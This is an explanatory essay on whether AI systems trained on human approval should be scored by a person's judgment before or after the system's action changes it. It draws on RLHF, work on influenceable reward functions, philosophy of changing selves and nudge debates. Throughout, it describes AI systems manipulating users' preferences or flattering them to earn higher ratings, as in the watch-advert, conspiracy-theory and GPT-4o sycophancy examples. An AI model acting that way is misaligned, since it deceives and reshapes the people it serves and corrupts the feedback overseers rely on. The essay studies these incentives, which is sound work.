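# Judging an AI agent's action by its overseer's views before or after the action changes them

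## The problem of an action that changes its own judge

Many developers train AI systems on human approval. People rate what a system does, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. The ratings are easiest to interpret when the system's actions don't change the raters. However, an assistant that talks with someone every day can change what that person believes, what they care about and how they rate the assistant. A developer who trains on the ratings must then decide whether to use the person's judgment from before or after the change.

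Suppose an assistant can show its user an advert so well tailored to them that they will become obsessed with the product, an expensive brand of watch. If someone describes this effect to the user beforehand and asks whether the assistant should show the advert, the user says no. A month after watching it, watches have become the great pleasure of the user's life, and they rate the advert among the most helpful things the assistant ever did for them. Both verdicts are sincere. The problem is which one to train the assistant on, since training on the earlier verdict produces an assistant that withholds the advert, and training on the later one produces an assistant that shows it to the next user. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on getting AI systems to disclose what they know, gives a similar example with an advert for paperclips.

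### Overseers, approval and reward models

An AI system's overseer is the person whose evaluations guide or train it. This may be a paid rater in a laboratory and is often the user in a consumer product. Approval is the rating the overseer gives an action, or would give it, not a measurement of the outcome. A chess program that learns only from wins and losses, for example, learns without approval.

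The alignment researcher Paul Christiano based a design for AI agents on this idea. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur predicts how highly a human called Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh need not rate anything himself. At chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think good, which may not be the best ones, but Christiano expects the design's mistakes to be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur becomes half-hearted, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its owner. Christiano also saw that "the rating Hugh would give" is less definite than it looks, because long reflection might change Hugh's priorities. He suggested using what Hugh would say after a few hours at a desk under normal conditions. This deals with changes caused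 by thinking, but the advert is a harder case because the action being judged causes the change.

Present-day language models learn from approval by a more roundabout route, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey for statisticians. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers written by people. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. In one pair from a public dataset, the question was whether the model knew who the South African president was, and the rater preferred an answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa, with a caution that political positions change, to one naming Jacob Zuma. From many such comparisons the developers fit a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. The standard assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring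 *y* to another answer *y′* depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *y′*)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

A gap of zero between two answers' scores means raters are equally likely to choose either, and a gap of two means they choose the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. The last stage is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the language model's earlier behaviour.

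The function *r* takes the prompt and the answer as inputs, but not the state of the rater. It therefore treats verdicts given before and after the advert as if they came from one unchanging judge. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the difficulty to existing methods' assumption that preferences are fixed, which is not true of real users.

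### What the overseer knows, wants and says

An action can raise its own rating by changing what the overseer knows, what they want, or only what they say, and the difference between these matters a good deal.

The first case is a change in what the overseer knows. The assistant tells the user that the maker has recalled the watch they were about to buy. The user still wants a reliable watch, but now approves of a different purchase. The later rating is the better one to train on if the recall is real, and worthless if the assistant invented it. Either way, someone could check the change against the facts.

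A change in wants can't be checked this way. The user who watched the advert may believe nothing new about watches and simply care about them more. Comparing the two ratings shows that the person has changed, but not whether the change was for the better. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes momentary urges, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, and an action may strengthen one of these at the expense of another. Wants can also change without an advert. Psychologists have long found that people value an option more after choosing it, and Kanwal and Tran report that this effect is most common when the initial preference was weak or uncertain. Some of a buyer's later satisfaction may therefore come simply from having bought the item.

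Finally, a person's report can change while their knowledge and wants stay the same. In experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent mortality rate. A flattering tone might plausibly make people view an assistant's answer more favourably too. This matters because the training process receives only reports. A person's requests are also reports, and as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out, a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies.

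The reverse mismatch also occurs. In the experiment behind *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), personalised AI advice changed what participants did, but the researchers detected no corresponding change in how participants evaluated the AI. Participants whose advice was personalised to their context reported feeling more influenced, but they showed no significant increase in confidence and did not view the agent more positively. One experiment cannot establish how common this is, but it does mean that steady ratings are poor evidence that an assistant has left its users unchanged.

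In practice, beliefs are hard to separate from wants. If the user now thinks that a fine watch is the mark of a serious person, that could be a belief or a value. Carroll and colleagues avoid having to choose by putting everything that affects a person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, into one "cognitive state", which they write as θ. Kanwal and Tran give beliefs and preferences separate symbols, but they treat both as quantities that a system can only infer from what people do and say. A single symbol makes the problem easier to state, but deciding whether a particular change was acceptable requires separating the two. Deceiving a person is a different wrong from altering their tastes, which may not be wrong at all.

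### Two standards and the first objection to each

The pre-action standard scores an action by the preferences the overseer held before the action could affect them. The post-influence standard scores it by the preferences the overseer holds afterwards. The two standards give the advert completely different scores.

The obvious objection to the pre-action standard is that the earlier judge may be ignorant. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder and baffled top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use the move to show how far a capable system's choices can exceed its overseers' understanding. An overseer who rated the move when it was played would have trained AlphaGo not to play it. The later verdict is easy to trust in Go because the experts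 valued winning both before and after the move, and the game settled who was right. A person who turns down a friendship, a faith or a course of study may also be ignorant of something, but may have no equally fixed goal against which to judge the choice later.

The post-influence standard is open to the opposite objection, that the action may have made the later judge agree. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. But the assistant's training rewards her eventual satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content about it. Her contentment is real, but the assistant helped produce it, so it is weak evidence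 that the assistant served her well. *Eliciting latent knowledge* raises the same worry about far more powerful systems, for which making people's future selves very happy with an outcome might be much easier than securing a good one.

Measuring satisfaction more accurately would not solve this problem. As Kanwal and Tran argue, a score for satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that gains their compliance by shaping what they want. Suppose one assistant helps Alice become healthy, another talks her out of caring about her health, and she is equally pleased with both. The post-influence standard gives both assistants the same score.

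### Approval of this action and approval of later ones

A developer must decide not only whose verdict counts for a single action, but also how many verdicts the agent should try to raise. An agent that maximises approval of its current action gives no weight to the ratings its later actions will receive. An agent that maximises future approval looks for the action that begins the best-rated sequence. Reinforcement learning usually works the second way, by adding up reward over many steps.

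In an invented example, the user rates the assistant's ordinary replies 6 out of 10 and would rate the advert 2 when it appears. Once converted, they rate every reply about watches 9. An agent that maximizes only the current rating gives the ordinary reply. Over two exchanges, ordinary replies total 12 points, compared with 11 for starting with the advert. Starting with the advert scores higher over three exchanges, by 20 to 18, and over ten, by 83 to 60. An agent that maximizes the total over three or more exchanges therefore shows the advert first, even though the user disapproves of it when they see it and every rating is honest. Most of the points come from the user's ratings after conversion. Adding up future approval thus gives most of the weight to the changed overseer's views, even if the developer never chose the post-influence standard, and so rewards the agent for making the overseer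 easier to please.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of the point. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards in a task. An agent that maximises only the reward for its current step has no incentive to control those beyond that step. Its behaviour need not be short-sighted, since the overseer can approve of an action because it will probably be useful later. In *MONA*, a blog post about the same research, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish foresight that comes from the person giving the rating from foresight that comes from the optimisation process. When it comes from the rater, the agent gains by following plans whose value the rater can see in advance.

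The one-step agent can still influence its next rating, for instance by persuading the rater that a bad action will turn out well. If the user rates the advert only after it has taken effect, the score for that single step might also be 9 instead of 2, and the agent would prefer to show the advert without any planning ahead. Arbital discusses a version of Christiano's proposal in which Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters after the event. It says that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", but concedes in parentheses that what Hugh does later depends on what Arthur does now. That assurance seems too strong when the advert is available, because the rating Arthur predicts for showing it would come from a Hugh who has already seen it.

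### Incentives without intentions

This problem can arise even if the assistant doesn't want to convert anyone. Carroll and colleagues say an objective has an influence incentive when every policy (rule for choosing actions) that does best under it makes the person's way of evaluating things develop differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing. The definition depends only on which behaviour scores highest, so it applies whatever goes on inside the system and whether or not the influence is bad. For example, an objective that rewards a tutor for its pupils' eventual love of poetry would very likely qualify.

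Training can lead a system to follow such an incentive without anyone planning it. If some replies happen to shift users in a direction that leads to better ratings, the updates make similar replies more common. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reserve the word "intent" for a system that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. In their example, a video recommender optimised for viewing time might steer people into a long series, where they keep watching because of the hours they have already watched, even if nobody at the company thought of this. However, a system with too little data or training may never discover the behaviour that the incentive rewards.

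OpenAI had a milder, related problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added, among several other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Early test users had seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after its release began, and judged that the user ratings had probably made the behaviour worse. The episode shows that training on users' approval can contribute to behaviour the developer did not intend. It does not show that the model changed anyone's values, since people who reward flattery may have liked it all along.

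A few days before that account, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would instead give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This is sensible for a user who enjoys flattery today and regrets it next month, but it would make things worse for the user who has seen the advert, because by next month they are delighted.

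## Choosing between a person's earlier and later judgment

Philosophers and economists were debating whether to trust a person's earlier or later judgment long before AI assistants were trained on ratings. People take jobs, have children and move abroad knowing that the step will probably change what they care about, and governments design forms and menus in ways that change what people choose. Most of the arguments concern how people should decide about their own future or how far a government may steer its citizens, but they also give reasons for trusting one of an overseer's verdicts over another.

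### Reasons to trust the earlier judgment

The main argument for the pre-action standard is that approval produced by an action cannot justify that action. If later approval were enough to justify influence, brainwashing would be acceptable whenever it worked. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends testing public policies by people's own judgments, but he admits some discomfort about policies that pass the test by changing people's preferences. He recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

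Later approval can be uninformative even without manipulation. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) adapts Elizabeth Harman's example of a woman, Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. A child conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, while a child conceived in three months would face no such risk. If Deborah conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait. But she would be just as glad of the other child if she waited, so her later gladness can't help her decide, whereas her present preference for a healthy child can.

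People sometimes deliberately give their earlier judgment authority over their later judgment. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social and political theorist Jon Elster takes his main example of this from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, block their ears with wax and ignore any order to release him. If the crew were rated by what Ulysses wanted during the song, they would score badly for doing what he had asked beforehand.

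Ulysses is an easy case because the song's effect wears off, and he then agrees with his earlier self. Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, whose story Pettigrew retells, never returns to his earlier view. As a young socialist, he signs a document giving the estates he will inherit to the peasants who farm them. Only his wife can cancel it, and she promises to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, he is no longer a socialist and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the man asking is in an important sense not the man she made the promise to. However, the older man might reply that he has since learned something about land and peasants, and nothing in the story rules this out.

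Both men foresaw the change and asked someone to resist it. Alice did the same when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Most users of an assistant have made no such request, so a developer who holds them to their earlier preferences is restricting them without being asked.

### Reasons to trust the later judgment

The later self has usually learned something, and has to live with the result. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide what to do partly based on what you wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far. A student might reasonably go to university partly because her late grandmother, who gave up a great deal for her education, wanted her to. He thinks a person can owe something similar to a past self who made sacrifices. But few people would let an abandoned childhood ambition decide their career.

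Appealing to the later self doesn't always give one answer, since the choice may determine which later self there is. In *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist considers someone who knows that they will wish they were single if they marry, and wish they were married if they stay single. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) explains that marriage would give this person perfectionist standards, which their marriage would then fail to meet. Bykvist's solution is to count only how a person feels about a life while leading it, so the comparison is between the married person's feelings about being married and the single person's feelings about being single.

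This removes the contradiction but brings back the worry about brainwashing. If the converted user is happier with a life full of watches than they would otherwise have been with an ordinary life, Bykvist's comparison appears to favour showing the advert.

### Four kinds of change

Education is the best case for the later judgment. A student who finds string quartets dull at eighteen and loves them at twenty-two can hear things in them that she couldn't hear before, and can often explain what she was missing. A teacher who learned only from her ratings at eighteen would have stopped playing them to her. A person may also welcome such a change beforehand. Pettigrew describes Giang, a serious man who doesn't value frivolity but would like to value it a little more. Giang expects that spending time with a certain friend will have this effect, and the pre-action standard would allow that friendship.

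Even so, a better-informed later self may not be the right judge of whether the learning was worthwhile. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, knows that writing her novel will raise her literary standards beyond what the novel achieves, and she will then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had.

With addiction, the earlier judgment should count for more if the question is whether to start. A non-smoker who would refuse a first cigarette, knowing how badly they would come to want the next, has a better claim to decide than the smoker they would become. But if the question is whether to stop, the person is already addicted when they make the earlier judgment. Sunstein describes Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started but can't quit until graphic pictures on cigarette packets put him off. Ted has his considered wish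 and his craving at the same time, so a rule for choosing between earlier and later judgments doesn't determine which to follow.

Pettigrew similarly distinguishes temptation from a real change in values. Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion, is terrified on his deathbed and asks for a priest. Pettigrew suspects that Bill's values have not changed and that fear has broken the usual link between them and his actions. Brenda, also an atheist, spends several days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and comes to believe in God. She has a car accident on the way home and, as she is dying, she too asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks her request expresses her true values. The two requests could be identical, so the wording alone would not show whose values had changed.

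With depression, the better judgment can come first or second. A severely depressed person may refuse treatment because nothing seems worth the effort, then be grateful after recovering that someone persisted. The later judgment is more trustworthy in this case, but the earlier one is more trustworthy when a healthy person becomes depressed. The healthy judgment is preferable because of the person's state of mind, regardless of when they made it. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which developers fit a therapy chatbot's reward model to the current preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

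Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) deals with wants that shrink to fit what is available, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. The title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Someone with no prospect of an education may likewise stop wanting one and report being satisfied. This makes it risky to judge an action by the person's later views, since they may no longer miss an option the action removed. Their earlier views can be unreliable for the same reason, because a person who never had the option may already want too little.

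Elster did not object to every adjustment of this kind. He distinguished adaptation that happens without a person's awareness from a deliberate effort to want what one can have, and from learning, where someone tries something and finds they like it. One sign he used was reversibility, since a preference that switches back whenever the options change is probably an adaptation, while the effects of learning tend to last. This sign helps little with the watch advert, because an obsession can last too.

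### When the earlier self cannot know

Sometimes the earlier self lacks knowledge that no description could supply. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a person with a single chance to become a vampire, one that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. The person's friends and relatives have all become vampires and say it is wonderful, but they now judge as vampires, while the person deciding is still human.

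*Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes two definitions from Paul's book. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they could not have learned without having it. It is personally transformative if it substantially changes their core preferences or how they experience being themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example of both. Before such an experience, a person can't properly imagine the outcome or assume that they will still have their present preferences when it arrives. A pre-action rating of the outcome is therefore partly a guess, even if someone has described the consequences honestly.

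Paul suggests that people can choose such experiences for what they reveal. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage in which Paul says that even choices that lead to hardship involve discovering what it is like to live with them. That may be a good reason for someone deciding about their own life, but it is a much weaker reason for anyone else to change that person.

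Pettigrew is more optimistic about predicting how a person's values will change. He treats their future values as an uncertain fact about the world, to which they can assign probabilities using evidence from other people's lives. For example, he cites research that found that training as a police officer itself shifts people's values to fit the job, so a recruit can expect a similar shift.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard considers changes that people work towards over a long time. A student might take a music course to learn to love classical music. She dimly senses its value and regards her present taste as something to improve. For Callard, the student's reasons make full sense only in light of the value she is trying to acquire, so the later self sets the standard for the earlier one. This account fits education well, but it doesn't support the watch advert, because the user never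 set out to love watches.

### Averaging over a person's selves

Pettigrew declines to choose between the earlier and later self. He compares a person to a corporation made up of their selves at different times, with the present self as its chief executive, deciding on behalf of them all. The value of an option *a* is then a weighted average:

*U*(*a*) = α₁*U*₁(*a*) + α₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + αₙ*U*ₙ(*a*).

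Here *U*ᵢ(*a*) is the value the self at time *i* would place on the life that follows from *a*. The weights αᵢ are zero or more and add up to 1. When the outcome is uncertain, the present self averages over the possibilities using their current beliefs about how likely each is.

His example is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. Suppose her past and present selves value the conservation life at 6 and the police life at 2. If she chooses conservation, her values stay the same, so that life scores 6. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and her later self will value the police life at 18. If her later self has weight *w*, the police life scores 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*, or 2 + 16*w*, which is more than 6 when *w* is above 1/4. It scores about 7.3 if her past, present and later selves count equally, and 5.2 if her later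 self has a weight of one fifth.

Pettigrew shows that equal weights can favour adapting to almost anything, even though they may look neutral. The same numbers could describe a woman in an oppressive society who can either campaign for a modest improvement or come to approve of the oppression. Her approval would be worth 18 to her later self, so equal weights favour it. Pettigrew finds this conclusion intolerable. It is Elster's problem again, since she gets a higher average by reducing her wants to fit her circumstances.

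He suggests giving less weight to later selves whose values are far from the present self's, and argues that this also limits the influence of extreme ones. That works only if the weight falls about as fast as the later self's enthusiasm grows. If the later officer valued police life at 34 instead of 18, Aneri would choose conservation only if that self's weight were below 1/8. If the officer valued it at 66, the weight would have to be below 1/16. If the weight falls too slowly, anyone who can intensify a later self's enthusiasm, as the watch advert does, can tip the average toward the choice they want.

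To apply the rule, someone must predict what each later self would value under each option and put all these values on one scale. Some philosophers doubt that even two selves of the same person can be compared this way. The person applying the rule must then set the weights. Pettigrew finds few constraints on these, and those are more moral than rational. He suggests giving extra weight to selves who share the present self's memories and values, or whose sacrifices have benefited the present self. Two reasonable people could consider all this and still weight the same future differently.

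### "As judged by themselves", before or after?

Economists and lawyers have debated a more practical version of this question. A nudge, such as automatic enrolment in a pension, presents options in a way that steers people without removing any of them. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and Sunstein said they aimed to make people better off "as judged by themselves". The phrase leaves open whether the judgment should come before or after the nudge.

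In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), the economist Robert Sugden argued that *Nudge* switched between two meanings of people's own judgment. The first is what they would choose with full information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. This covers many nudges, but Sugden thought it let policymakers treat their own view of a good choice as everyone's hidden preference. The second applies when people admit to acting against their better judgment, as when Thaler's dinner guests thanked him for taking away a bowl of nuts that was spoiling their appetites.

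Sugden suspected that such admissions were much less common. He imagined asking Jane, an overweight cafeteria customer, why she chooses cake over fruit. She might answer that she doesn't much want to live to a great age, that expert advice keeps changing, or that there is no need to be obsessive about resolutions. A policymaker who steers her towards the fruit may be doing her good, but can't claim to be following her judgment.

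Sunstein replied that many cases are straightforward because people already have clear aims. For example, Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and he is glad of his doctor's text messages. Sunstein also thought that many people would admit to a self-control problem, and 70 percent of the roughly 200 people in his online survey did. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, objected that the survey question covered any such problem, however small. He thought a better test was whether people used tools to constrain themselves, and cited a British betting firm whose "panic button" locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or about one for every 900 of its 2.7 million online users. Neither figure shows how many people want to be nudged, since admitting to a weakness is easy and the gamblers who most need the button may be the least likely to press it.

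Sunstein conceded that the test sometimes gives no single answer. For example, Mary is happy with a basic health plan if that is her default, and just as happy with an expensive one if that is her default instead. He thought that choosing between the defaults would require a direct inquiry into people's welfare, or evidence of what informed people pick when they have to choose for themselves. He thought the test still rules out some nudges. If a cafeteria puts salads at the front and a customer who takes one doesn't like it, the nudge has failed. The test protects people less against something that can also make the customer like the salad.

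Sugden thought it was a mistake to contrast before and after, because people's judgments depend on context. He used Sunstein's example of Thomas, whose doctor recommends an operation and stresses what Thomas could lose without it. Thomas agrees. Shortly before surgery, he looks at a website that frames the choice the opposite way, and he may wish he had refused. Both judgments come after the doctor's nudge, and their order is no reason to prefer either.

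In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) agree that the test is indeterminate for transformative choices, because people may be happy whichever option they choose. They think measures of welfare might resolve this, despite serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared.

Requiring approval both before and after the action is a natural repair, but Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, shows that this can fail. Suppose someone without children values becoming a parent at 128 and remaining childless at 120. If they become a parent, they will value that life at only 12, and the childless alternative at 8. They prefer parenthood both before and after becoming a parent, yet a nudge towards it would leave them with a life they value at 12 when they could have had one they valued at 120. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight and the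 later self one quarter, parenthood scores 99 and childlessness 120.

Pettigrew would therefore approve a nudge only if the person's weighted averages favoured it both before and after. He admits that the weights are hard to discover and that many people have never set any. For those people, he would require strong evidence that they would have set weights that favoured the nudge. He doesn't want governments to set the weights for them, because a body with so much power over people's lives should not decide what they want.

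### What a designer still has to decide

Neither standard works for every case. A designer who applies one of them to everyone will make mistakes, either with people like Charlie or with people like the user who saw the advert. To treat these cases differently, the designer needs an account of when a person is in a good position to judge, and a way to recognise this without relying on what the person says at the time. Averaging the two judgments requires someone to choose the weights. Users may never have thought about them, and a developer that sets them for millions of people has some of the power that Pettigrew would deny to governments.

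A further question is how long requests like Alice's should stay in force. Ulysses could tell his crew to untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens. But Alice can't list in advance the good reasons she may one day have to change her mind about food, so her assistant will have to tell them apart from a craving.

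## Writing the choice as an objective

To train a system on a user's judgment, a developer needs an objective, a rule that turns everything that happens into one number for the system to maximise. Deciding to respect the user's judgment isn't enough to define that rule, because the developer must still choose which version of the user scores each step, including steps the user lived through as a different version. Carroll and colleagues wrote out eight such rules and worked out how a system would behave if it maximised each one perfectly. Across their examples, every rule either rewards influence that seems objectionable or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

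### A decision process with a changing judge

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that scores each step. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The reward function never changes, so the model can't describe a user whose views change.

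Carroll and colleagues introduce the dynamic reward Markov decision process, which adds a set Θ of the person's possible cognitive states. The transition rule covers both the world and the person, giving the probability of the next pair (*s′*, θ′) from the current pair (*s*, θ) and the action *a*. Each θ also has its own reward function, *R*(θ; *s*, *a*, *s′*), which is the score that a person in state θ would give to that step. The person need not be in state θ when the step happens. For example, someone who is sober can say what a bartender should serve them when they are drunk, and may give a different answer once they are drunk.

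Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function in a given state as whatever the best available method for learning that person's evaluations would produce, including their biases. They doubt that everyone has a single true underlying reward function, and they expect that developers couldn't recover it even if it existed.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the highest expected total when a person in state θ scores every step. If one policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach, the designer can use it. When no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. The designer must then decide which θ's scores to use, and can't derive that decision from the mathematics.

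The designer still has to choose an objective even if θ is treated as part of the state of the world and a single reward function depends on it, because that function has to score steps on which two versions of the person disagree. If it always uses the person's state at that moment, the designer has picked one of the eight rules, perhaps without noticing. Carroll and colleagues also prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent any objective the designer picks, provided that its states record the full history, so changing preferences don't necessarily require a new kind of algorithm.

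### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing puts him in his natural state at the next step, whatever he was before. Natural Bob gives −100 to each step where the system shows the material and +10 to each step where it does nothing. Converted Bob gives +100 to showing it and −100 to doing nothing. The values for doing nothing come from a second example, about exercise, which they describe as mathematically indistinguishable from this one. Natural Bob would object to seeing the material even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and converted Bob would want it even if he stopped being one. The problem is normatively ambiguous because the best policy for natural Bob is never to show the material, while the best for converted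 Bob is always to show it.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system shows him the material three times. He is natural at the first step and converted at the second and third. Number the steps from 0 to *n* − 1, let θₜ be Bob's state at step *t* and θₙ his state after the last step, and let *R*(θ, *t*) be the score that Bob in state θ gives to step *t*. Three simple objectives give the same events very different totals:

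Real-time reward: Σₜ *R*(θₜ, *t*) = −100 + 100 + 100 = +100.

Initial reward: Σₜ *R*(θ₀, *t*) = −100 − 100 − 100 = −300.

Final reward: Σₜ *R*(θₙ, *t*) = 100 + 100 + 100 = +300.

Doing nothing for three steps leaves Bob unchanged and scores +30 under all three objectives. A system that maximises real-time or final reward therefore converts Bob, while one that maximises initial reward leaves him alone.

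Under real-time reward, converting Bob scores higher than leaving him alone only when at least three steps remain. Over two steps, showing him the material scores −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing scores 20. Under final reward, converting him scores higher even over a single step, because Bob rates being shown the material +100 once he has seen it, but rates being left alone only +10 if he hasn't.

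### Defining influence against inaction

Bob would have stayed as he was without the system, but many people change anyway. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare each policy with an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. The person's states under inaction follow some probability distribution, which they call the natural reward evolution. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

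P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ₋₁ | inaction).

An objective creates an influence incentive if this holds for every policy that is optimal under it. The definition covers keeping someone the same as well as changing them. If converted Bob would otherwise have lost interest, a system that keeps him interested is influencing him.

Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive also covers side effects. It is broader than the earlier approach of Tom Everitt and colleagues, who used diagrams of cause and effect to ask whether an agent could score higher by controlling the person's reward function. Under the broader definition, an objective that rewards only random behaviour can create an influence incentive if behaving randomly happens to change the person. The agent gains nothing from that change, but someone who wants to know what will happen to the person still has reason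 to count it.

### Real-time and final reward

Real-time reward is meant to let the person living through a moment be the one who judges it. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks roughly follow this objective, since each click comes from the user as they are at the time. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if the changed person gives higher scores on average, a long enough planning horizon always creates an influence incentive.

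The result is harder to defend in another example, where every version of the person wants the system to do nothing. At first, the person scores inaction 5 and influence 0. Once influenced, they score inaction 25 and further influence 20. Doing nothing for three steps earns 15 points of real-time reward, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore acts against the wishes of both versions of the person, only because the second scores everything higher.

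A defender of real-time reward can reply that the later self is better off, and that this outweighs the earlier self's loss. That comparison requires both selves to use the same scale, which the method of collecting ratings does not guarantee. The defender might also say that if conversion were terrible, natural Bob would have scored it much lower than −100. At −500, converting him would total −300 over three steps. But converted Bob could then raise his own score to 400, bringing the total to +300. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and see no point at which the two Bobs would stop adjusting their scores.

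Final reward applies the post-influence standard to a whole interaction. Like that standard, it has the benefit of hindsight but the weakness of counting only the overseer's final views. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual training of language models on human comparisons resembles final reward if each word or part of a word counts as a step, because raters judge an answer after reading all of it. An answer could then win the comparison by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or omitting an awkward fact.

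### Initial reward and lock-in

Initial reward scores an action by the person's views before the action. It is appealing because, if later changes in the person can't affect the score, the system seems to have no reason to cause them. A developer would come close to using it by learning a user's present preferences and then training an assistant to satisfy them over long simulated conversations.

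But the first judgment the developer records may not be worth keeping. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first interacts with him. Under initial reward, showing him the material for three steps scores +300 and doing nothing scores −300, so the system keeps showing it, even though doing nothing would return him to his natural state. If he lost interest anyway, the highest-scoring policy would be to convert him again, although he would now object. This is lock-in, and updating the reward model from time to time may not end it, because Bob will give the same answers as before if he is still converted.

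A version of the cooking game *Overcooked* shows how lock-in can prevent even a harmless discovery. A person and a robot make soup together. Besides the team's score, the person gets up to one point of enjoyment for each onion they put in a pot and each plate of soup they deliver, depending on which task they prefer. Doing a task makes them like it more. At first, they enjoy only delivering soup. While walking back across the kitchen, they notice that they could easily help the team by dropping an onion into a pot on the way. That one onion would move their preferences halfway towards liking onions, and they would then want to divide the work differently. A robot that maximises initial reward would try to stop them from using the onion.

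Replacing initial reward with real-time reward only changes what the robot blocks. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a person who enjoys onions can get more enjoyment from each soup than one who enjoys plates. The robot therefore has reason to block the plates until the person gives up and learns to like onions.

### The poet who dislikes his life

Maximizing initial reward can also lead an agent to push a person away from the preferences that reward is based on. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

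Ambitious Derek values poetry highly, so an assistant that maximises initial reward keeps encouraging him to write. Once he lives as a poet, Derek is unhappy and rates each step −10. After a hundred such steps, his ratings total −1,000, while the total according to his first self is still rising. The assistant gains nothing from the change in his preferences itself, but it can't give ambitious Derek what he wanted without causing that change. A system whose objective ignores people's later preferences can therefore still change their preferences.

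Carroll and colleagues label this outcome undesirable, though they say such labels are their own moral judgments. A reader could disagree, because Derek wanted to write even at the cost of his happiness, and people do choose hard lives for something they value. This objection is weaker against another of their examples. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. His original self scores this result 0, the best score available, while his anxious self scores it −5. He wanted to drink more water, but he never said he was willing to become anxious about it.

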